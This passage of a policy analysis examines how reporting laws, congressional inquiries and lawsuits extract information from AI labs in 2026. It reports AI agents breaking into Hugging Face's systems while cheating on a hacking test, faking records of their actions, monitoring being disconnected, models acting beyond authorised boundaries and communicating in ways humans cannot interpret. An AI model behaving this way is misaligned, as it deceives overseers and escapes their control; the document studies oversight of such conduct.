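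Fire alarms have a different weakness, because they depend on somebody noticing the problem. When an agency wrongly refuses a farmer a subsidy, the farmer knows about it. Hugging Face could raise the alarm in July because the agents had broken into its systems. When a model misbehaves only inside a lab, nobody outside may be affected, so the alarm has to come from employees, invited evaluators or the lab itself. Incident-reporting laws try to solve this by requiring labs to report their own incidents.

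### Three reporting laws

California, New York and the European Union all require this, on different terms.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
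| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
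| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What the public sees | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2027 | An annual report from the new office | No incident reports so far |

The European fine is the only one that might deter a large lab from hiding something valuable. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, more than the $1 billion needed to deter the lab in the earlier example, which had a 5 per cent chance of getting caught.

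SB 53 also requires some reporting when nothing has gone wrong. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These are due every three months unless the lab sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries let officials monitor labs routinely, somewhat like a police patrol, but each lab chooses what to include in them.

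The public learns very little from any of this. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, partly because they may describe weaknesses an attacker could use. Its annual totals won't name the labs. If the first annual report lists two incidents, readers won't know whether one lab had both, or whether the other labs had none or didn't report any.

### Who decides that an incident happened

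California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
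- The lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave out a lot. Under the first, if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the lab would have to report the theft only if somebody was hurt.

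OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack, a break-in involving about 700 AI agents, under the law of the state where it has its headquarters. No death or injury has come to light, so the attack doesn't fit the definitions that require one. The fourth definition might apply, because OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions during a test that was supposed to measure hacking, not deception. But the lab would have to report this only if the faking showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The lab makes that judgement first, and its lawyers could defend either answer.

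New York's definition closely follows California's. Its deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, but Governor Kathy Hochul's office has described the clock as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred. Under that reading, a lab that took three weeks to decide whether an incident had occurred could report it on day 24 and still meet the deadline. Starting the clock when the lab first had good reason to suspect an incident would leave less room for delay.

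The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some ways. It includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if the AI caused them indirectly. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company has two days to report such a disruption and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that it is unsettled whether the Act's reporting duty covers the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says an internal model it never put on the market drove the intrusion.

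All three laws depend heavily on the lab to notice an incident and classify it correctly. An official can challenge the classification only after learning about the incident from another source. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from labs, and by including protections for whistleblowers.

### From a letter to contempt

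No federal law required labs to report incidents of this kind to Congress, so members had to ask. A congressional inquiry can escalate in five steps, and different people control each one.

| Step | Who controls it | What a lab risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Bad publicity |
| Private briefing | Usually the leaders of a committee or subcommittee | Bad publicity, and perhaps a hearing |
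| Hearing | The chair, who belongs to the majority party | An empty chair on television, unless there is a subpoena |
| Subpoena | The committee, or its chair where the rules allow | A vote on contempt |
| Contempt | The full House or Senate | Prosecution, or a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena |

In the House, the minority party can insist on calling its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but only once the chair has scheduled the hearing. Many House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member.

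Contempt of Congress can bring up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A chamber can avoid the department by asking a court to enforce the subpoena, but this takes time. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, about its role in sex trafficking. Backpage refused to comply, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue. A judge ordered compliance in August, and the subcommittee published its findings in January 2017. Internal documents showed that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove signs of crime, which no outsider could have proved from the website. But the process took 15 months, in which an AI lab could release about four major models at the rate that Gomez and colleagues cite.

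The legal risk of lying also depends on how Congress seeks the information. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly mislead an investigation that a committee has authorised, and a witness who lies under oath risks a perjury charge. It's much less clear that a company commits a crime by misleading individual members who have only written to it. The company may therefore face little legal risk if it answers their letter falsely, which makes its answer weaker evidence.

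### The 23 questions

On 10 August 2026, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. Their letter asks OpenAI to release its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). As members of the minority, they couldn't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. On the same day, 19 members asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reported that a spokesman for Johnson had not responded to requests for comment.

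Some questions called for a timeline. Others were harder to answer with a press statement, such as how many times in the past year a model OpenAI was using internally had acted outside its authorised boundaries, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. The last question was what OpenAI still did not know.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and didn't provide the logs. It referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) listed nine matters that OpenAI had left unanswered. They included:

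- how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet from training or test environments
- whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as Reuters had reported
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place
- whether it had shared information about the attack with law enforcement or any government agency.

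The members demanded a guarantee that nothing similar would ever happen again, which OpenAI could not honestly give. They also wanted the raw logs, which other people could use to learn how to repeat the attack. A committee could have offered to read the logs in confidence.

But OpenAI must have known how it had classified its own models, so its silence suggests bad news, as with Grossman's box of apples. The inference is weaker for its silence on the number of unauthorised actions, which it might not have known.

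OpenAI's reply also left out warnings from employees, although the members had asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident. In October, 20 House Democrats wrote again, citing a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports the members' complaint that the August reply had not mentioned these warnings. The new letter contained 11 more sets of questions.

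Casar considered Anthropic's response to a similar letter no better. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company withheld its logs and did not fully answer most of the questions. It also gave no figure for how often its internal models had acted outside their limits.

The letters produced a public record of what each company would not disclose, which a future committee chair could turn into a subpoena with few changes.

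### Invitations and subpoenas

The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI on 3 August. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded records by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's spokesman responded publicly by pointing to the detailed report the company had already published.

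*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman was invited to Hawley's 30 September hearing and declined. An invitation can't compel a chief executive to attend, even when it comes from a chair in the majority party.

Five days later, the New York City Council questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026), the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said three of the companies agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Meta agreed without a threat. SpaceXAI did not appear even after the council issued a subpoena.

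The council learned little about the size of the risk. Menin concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the chance of a cataclysm and called their answers "troubling at best". An oath can discourage a witness from lying, but the witness still can't give an estimate that the company has never made. The companies also chose whom to send, and three of the four witnesses worked on policy.

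### Borrowed expertise

Legislators need staff who can tell a good answer from an evasive one, and Congress employs few of them. Its Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 staff, but Congress defunded it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since built up a technology team, but that team has to cover subjects ranging from vaccines to satellites.

Congress therefore relies on outside expertise, sometimes from the industry it wants to oversee. Witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on AI security included a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the labs founded (Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer organised nine private forums on AI for senators. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*,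 Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object that executives received extraordinary access while the press and public could not check their claims.

At Hawley's hearing, the outside experts came from organisations that test the labs. METR's president, Chris Painter, explained that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a larger effort to cheat. In his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stresses that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, could answer technical questions on the spot. When a senator asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways humans couldn't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen it in an OpenAI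 model.

This was much better evidence than senators could have gathered on their own. But METR's researchers knew these facts because OpenAI had let them in for six days. Hawley complained that the researchers couldn't query the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). A legislature that relies on outside experts is limited by the access the lab gives them.

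Painter asked the government and the labs to publish more about models' capabilities, how well safeguards work and incidents of unwanted behaviour. Several senators supported this, but *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will take control of both houses and their committees in January. Members who could only write letters in August will then be able to ask a chair from their own party for a hearing and a subpoena. Labs may answer letters more fully once refusing could lead to a subpoena, as the companies in New York seem to have done. Courts limit what a committee can compel, but a company's private records about an accident are a fairly ordinary thing to subpoena.

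Democrats haven't decided who will run the investigation. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. A special committee could hire a few good technical staff and keep them on one subject. If several committees investigate separately, each will need its own experts, and a lab may receive overlapping requests and answer only the easiest. The same committees also want to investigate Nvidia's chip sales and government surveillance.

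The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute a company for contempt of Congress. Democrats won't control the department even if they control Congress, because it answers to President Trump, whose administration has generally preferred to cooperate with the labs. A committee that can't rely on a prosecution may have to go to court itself, as the Senate did with Backpage.

Congress will find it harder to pass new reporting laws than to open new investigations, because the president can veto a bill but not a subpoena. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if everyone votes, they would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.

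### How three federal bills would move information

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They differ in how the regulator would find out that a model was dangerous.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies most on what labs report. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, a guest column by Kyler (2026), explains that labs would publish transparency reports and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the revised version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Officials could learn through these duties about work that never reaches the public. But a federal duty to report incidents has the same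 weakness as California's, because the lab still has to recognise that an incident has occurred.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An official could refuse to approve a model until the lab provided the evidence. This would restore some of the pressure to disclose in Grossman's model, without requiring officials to prove that the lab had hidden anything. The pressure would be weakest for a model that the lab never planned to release, because the lab wouldn't need approval to sell it.

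The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the strongest of the three bills. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, so they could find problems that the lab hadn't noticed or didn't consider reportable. The regulator could also require labs to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Officials can't enforce such limits without regular measurements, so this power would also give them regular information about the pace of research.

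Such inspectors would cost much more than a reporting form, and the government would have to recruit people whom the labs also want to hire. The draft would also take effect slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

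### Lobbying and too much paper

Most AI bills never become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Labs can also influence the contents of the bills that survive. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After lobbying by technology companies and negotiations with the governor, the final law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

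Some lobbying improves a law, since a lab's engineers know which reports would be useless or dangerous to publish. Altman told Congress in June that it should fund AI testing and not require approval for models. That position is defensible, but it also benefits his company, which would otherwise need the approvals. Legislators with few technical staff may struggle to judge how much of such advice to take.

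A more basic objection is that broad reporting duties produce many reports but little useful information. American banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and money transmitters, must report suspicious transactions, and together they file more than four million reports a year. A bank can face serious penalties for failing to report a money launderer but faces little penalty for reporting an innocent customer, so it reports whenever it is in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) and found that very large fines can make the reports less useful, because investigators can no longer pick out the important ones.

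AI labs could easily create the same problem. Suppose a law required labs to report every evaluation run that an automated monitor flagged as suspicious, and the monitor flagged 1 per cent of the runs Anthropic searched. Officials would receive about 1,400 reports. If all three real incidents were among them, with one run each, officials would have to read about 470 reports for each incident they found.

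California's law currently has the opposite fault, because its definitions are so narrow that labs may rarely have to file. A lower threshold would be an improvement, and it could be set without requiring a long report on every minor failure. A law could require each lab to count the times a model acted outside its authorised boundaries, describe each event in a line or two, and keep the full logs. A regulator could then ask for the logs of any event that looked odd, if it had staff who could read them.

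## Courts: evidence by order and limits on other overseers

Congress may have to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, as the Senate did with Backpage, but someone suing an AI lab already has a judge overseeing the case. In an American civil case, each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests, including embarrassing ones, and its employees must answer questions under oath. If a lab refuses, the judge can fine it or, in an extreme case, rule against it without a trial.

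A lab that expects a lawsuit also has to keep the relevant records, even if it would normally delete them. If a federal judge finds that a company destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. The company is then much like Grossman's seller who won't say how many apples are in the box. If the company was merely careless, the judge can only repair the damage to the other side's case.

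Judges can also act before evidence disappears. In October 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents faster in a trade-secret suit brought by Apple. The judge called Apple's concerns about the preservation of evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*).

A plaintiff's lawyer can question a lab's engineer even when the lab would rather refuse, whereas METR needed Anthropic's agreement to interview its staff. But the questions have to be relevant to the lawsuit, so a newspaper suing over copyright can't look for evidence about biological weapons. The judge can also refuse a request if its burden outweighs its likely benefit.

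### From complaint to verdict

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who only worries that a lab skips its safety tests lacks standing. Businesses with a more specific grievance can lack it too. In November 2024, a court dismissed a suit against OpenAI by two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, on standing grounds, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

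Labs that are sued usually ask for early dismissal. To survive, the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the plaintiff generally has to find them without seeing the lab's files. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. xAI's claim may have been wrong. But if OpenAI did know, the proof is probably in its own messages, and xAI needed a plausible complaint to obtain them.

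Once discovery begins, a lab can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. This privilege covers legal advice, so a lab can't hide a failed safety test by emailing the result to a lawyer. Litigants still have long disputes over what the privilege covers. Authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted a collection of pirated books. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI in Danger* that OpenAI first said it had stopped using the books, then withdrew that explanation, and that a court ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. In February 2026 Law360 reported that OpenAI could withhold attorney communications, so the authors may have lost part of what they had won.

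Trade secrets get weaker protection. The lab has to produce them, but under a protective order, which typically lets the other side's lawyers and experts use the material only for that case. An expert who came across an unrelated danger in a lab's files might need the judge's permission to warn anyone. Documents filed with the court are normally public, but either side can ask the judge to seal them. Most of the material exchanged in discovery is never filed, so the public never sees it.

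Many cases then settle. Anthropic paid book authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of half a million works. Tangermann notes that authors and publishers had sought similar internal messages just before the settlement. The payment was about 0.16 per cent of Anthropic's reported $965 billion valuation (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026), so a leading lab can afford to settle many cases whose documents it would rather keep private. But a settlement can also require disclosure. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies had to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public.

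OpenAI's terms of use send most disputes with American consumers to private arbitration instead of court, and outsiders can't read the arbitrator's files. People who never used the product haven't agreed to those terms, so an injured bystander may be able to make more evidence public than an injured customer.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business on a nonprofit.

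The suit exposed documents that no inspector or auditor would have thought to request. Brockman wrote in his private journal in 2017 that it would be a lie to profess commitment to the nonprofit and then convert it three months later. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, testified about a 52-page memo to board members that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, it said publicly only that he was not consistently candid. The trial also put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Musk OpenAI Lawsuit Verdict*.

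None of this decided the case. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict on 18 May 2026. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's conclusion. Musk promised to appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

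Whether Musk had sued in time had to be decided at trial because the two sides disagreed about what he had known and when. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* recounts testimony that Musk had read only the first page of some documents about OpenAI's plans. As an insider, Musk had ample opportunity to find out. An outsider may have a better excuse for suing late, but will also find it much harder to discover grounds for a lawsuit.

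Evidence from one case can also help in another. Newspapers and authors suing OpenAI over copyright learned of Brockman's journal only when documents from Musk's case became public, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In March a judge ordered OpenAI to give them portions of it.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

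The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The newspaper's lawyers wanted records of ChatGPT's responses to users to show that it reproduced those articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversation logs it would otherwise have deleted. One user tried to intervene, calling the order mass surveillance, and Wang replied that the judiciary "is not a law enforcement agency", according to SoylentNews. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

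The two sides then fought over which logs OpenAI would hand over. The publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. They wanted all 20 million, but OpenAI wanted to search them and produce only the ones that involved the publishers' work.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that, by the publishers' own estimates, only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. The rest belonged to people who had no part in the case and no chance to object. OpenAI was removing names and contact details, but a conversation about somebody's finances or immigration status can be private even without a name. OpenAI also complained that the court had protected the Times' own chat logs from the same kind of disclosure.

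This objection was serious, but if OpenAI had run the search, the publishers would have seen only what it found, and conversations that didn't copy articles were relevant to OpenAI's defence. National Law Review lists the safeguards that satisfied Wang: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, ruling that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop its models repeating protected text, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

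The logs were fairly favorable to OpenAI. Its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, and PPC Land reports that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The publishers have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence and misrepresenting its ability to search its data. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the penalties could include barring OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations.

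In September 2026 the public got its first good look at the internal evidence. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, and Microsoft had recorded click-through rates to newspaper sites that were 83 to 93 per cent lower from its chatbot than from its search engine. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports these figures and quotes a lawyer as saying that most of the case materials remain sealed. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'* reports that Brockman answered "ah nice" when an OpenAI researcher told him about a "hack" to get around the Times' paywall.

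Both sides have asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the requests were still pending in November. According to The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft*, a ruling isn't expected until 2027.

The publishers' experts were there to look for newspaper articles in the twenty million conversations. This is frustrating for anyone interested in safety, because the same logs could show how often ChatGPT helps people plan violence.

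### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and the shooter opened another. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, 30 people who were at the school sued in September, and the provincial government is also suing.

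The September complaints allege that OpenAI's safety investigators wanted to alert the police and that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes a complaint that makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but can't yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the account of who was involved is false and that the investigators report to him. Emails and sworn testimony could establish who is right if the case gets that far.

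OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia would be a better place to hear them. In a copyright case brought by Canadian news organisations, it argued that the United States was clearly a better place than Ontario (Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala, *Goliath v. Goliath*, 2026). The cases differ, and both arguments may have been reasonable. But the choice of country affects the evidence, since Canadian procedure generally lets lawyers question fewer of a company's employees before trial. British Columbia opposes the move, arguing that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026).

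On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had wanted to seal all of them, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation among other reasons. The judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and she allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. A central issue, according to the ruling quoted in CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged answers to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

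The public already knew part of this, because the magazine Mother Jones had published some of the conversations. The suits have added OpenAI's account of who supervises its investigators, and much fuller logs through the December order. The suits haven't yet revealed why nobody called the police. The public might have learned less if the parties had settled. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, says OpenAI walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

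### Limits on inspections

Courts also restrict what other overseers can do. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so an official who wants to search a lab's records may need a warrant or a substitute for one.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court let police inspect a junkyard without a warrant because the state closely regulated the trade. It set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest, the surprise inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit the inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search.

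*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggested that the exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because hotels had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before they had to comply. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

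A federal law that let inspectors enter Anthropic and read any records they chose would therefore be legally risky. Congress could argue that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry, like guns and mines, and a detailed licensing system would support that argument, but AI labs have no long history of regulation. It would be safer to let a lab challenge a demand quickly before a judge while keeping the disputed records intact. The Court suggested something similar in *Patel*, saying that police who feared tampering could guard a hotel register until a hearing.

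The Fourth Amendment may also limit private auditors if the law forces a lab to admit them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI quoted by thezvi, thinks the auditor-access provision in Anthropic's draft bill has Fourth Amendment problems. Labs that invite METR in avoid the issue because they have consented.

### Limits on compelled disclosure

A law that makes a company publish something also has to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts are fairly relaxed when the government requires businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, but much stricter when it makes a company express an opinion.

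A 2022 California law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take positions on contested political subjects. The state later agreed not to enforce them.

xAI has used the First Amendment against another California law, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. It also argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. A district judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument that transparency serves "an important governmental interest".

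Legislators can reduce the constitutional risk by asking labs for facts. The number of times a model escaped from a test environment is a fact even if it embarrasses the lab. A lab could more plausibly object to publishing its opinion on whether its model endangers civilisation. The risk is also smaller when the report goes to a regulator in confidence, though the public then learns less.

### Judges as a check on government

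In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the action, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. She based this partly on the Pentagon's own records, in which it complained of Anthropic's hostility in the press. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while that case continued.

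Judicial review matters for safety oversight because a government that can shut down dangerous models can also call a model dangerous when it merely dislikes the company. A judge can make officials produce their reasons. But Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic would have had a harder case against the controls that forced it to withdraw two models in June.

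Labs can also use the courts to slow down a legitimate regulator. In September 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its dealings with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, months after first asking for the information. OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI has every right to seek a review, but the commissioner has to wait while the court considers it.

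### A judge's permission to halt a model

Anthropic's draft federal bill would make the courts even more important. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could try to stop a dangerous model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

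After the supply-chain dispute, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge to check the president's power over it. Bullock criticizes the bill but accepts that weaker emergency powers make some sense if one expects the executive to abuse them.

The judge would probably have little evidence to go on. Commerce would bring the lab's own reports, any incident reports, and any findings from outside evaluators. The lab would respond through its own engineers, who would know far more about the model than anyone else in court. Both sides would at least be heard, whereas the secret US surveillance court usually hears only one. The judge could appoint a neutral expert and read trade secrets in private, but there would be no time for ordinary discovery. The publishers first asked OpenAI for chat logs in May 2024, and Stein's decision came 20 months later.

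Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill makes it needlessly hard for the government to suspend a model. According to thezvi, he complains that the agency would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The bill would also stop state courts from suspending models. A better version would let the judge pause a model for a couple of weeks on fairly modest evidence and order the lab to hand over its test results and logs during the pause. A wrongful pause would cost the lab money, but it would be brief.

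### Lawsuits before and after the harm

The main objection to relying on courts is that they usually act too late. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could sue only after the shooting, and no one can sue over a near miss inside a lab if it injures nobody.

State attorneys general solve part of this problem because they can sue over misleading claims without identifying a specific victim, and many can demand documents before filing a case. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). But attorneys general still need some reason to suspect that a company broke the law.

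Defenders of liability reply that the threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm years before anyone sues, because a lab that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for dangers, fix them and keep proof that it did. After the first Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards. The suits may have contributed, although public anger would also have pushed it to do so.

The same expectation can also make labs write less down. Suppose a written safety review would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Victims of an accident would win $1 billion if there had been no review, but $2 billion if there had been one, because they could use the document to prove that the lab knew about the danger. The lab's expected damages are $20 million either way, so it has no financial reason to do the review, even though the review would halve the chance of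 an accident.

Good records often help the defence, because a lab that finds a danger and fixes it can show the jury how careful it was. Managers are most tempted to avoid keeping records when they expect bad news and intend to release the model anyway. In an antitrust case that Google lost in 2024, the judge described how the company had trained employees to avoid certain terms in writing and to copy in lawyers, and had let internal chats disappear.

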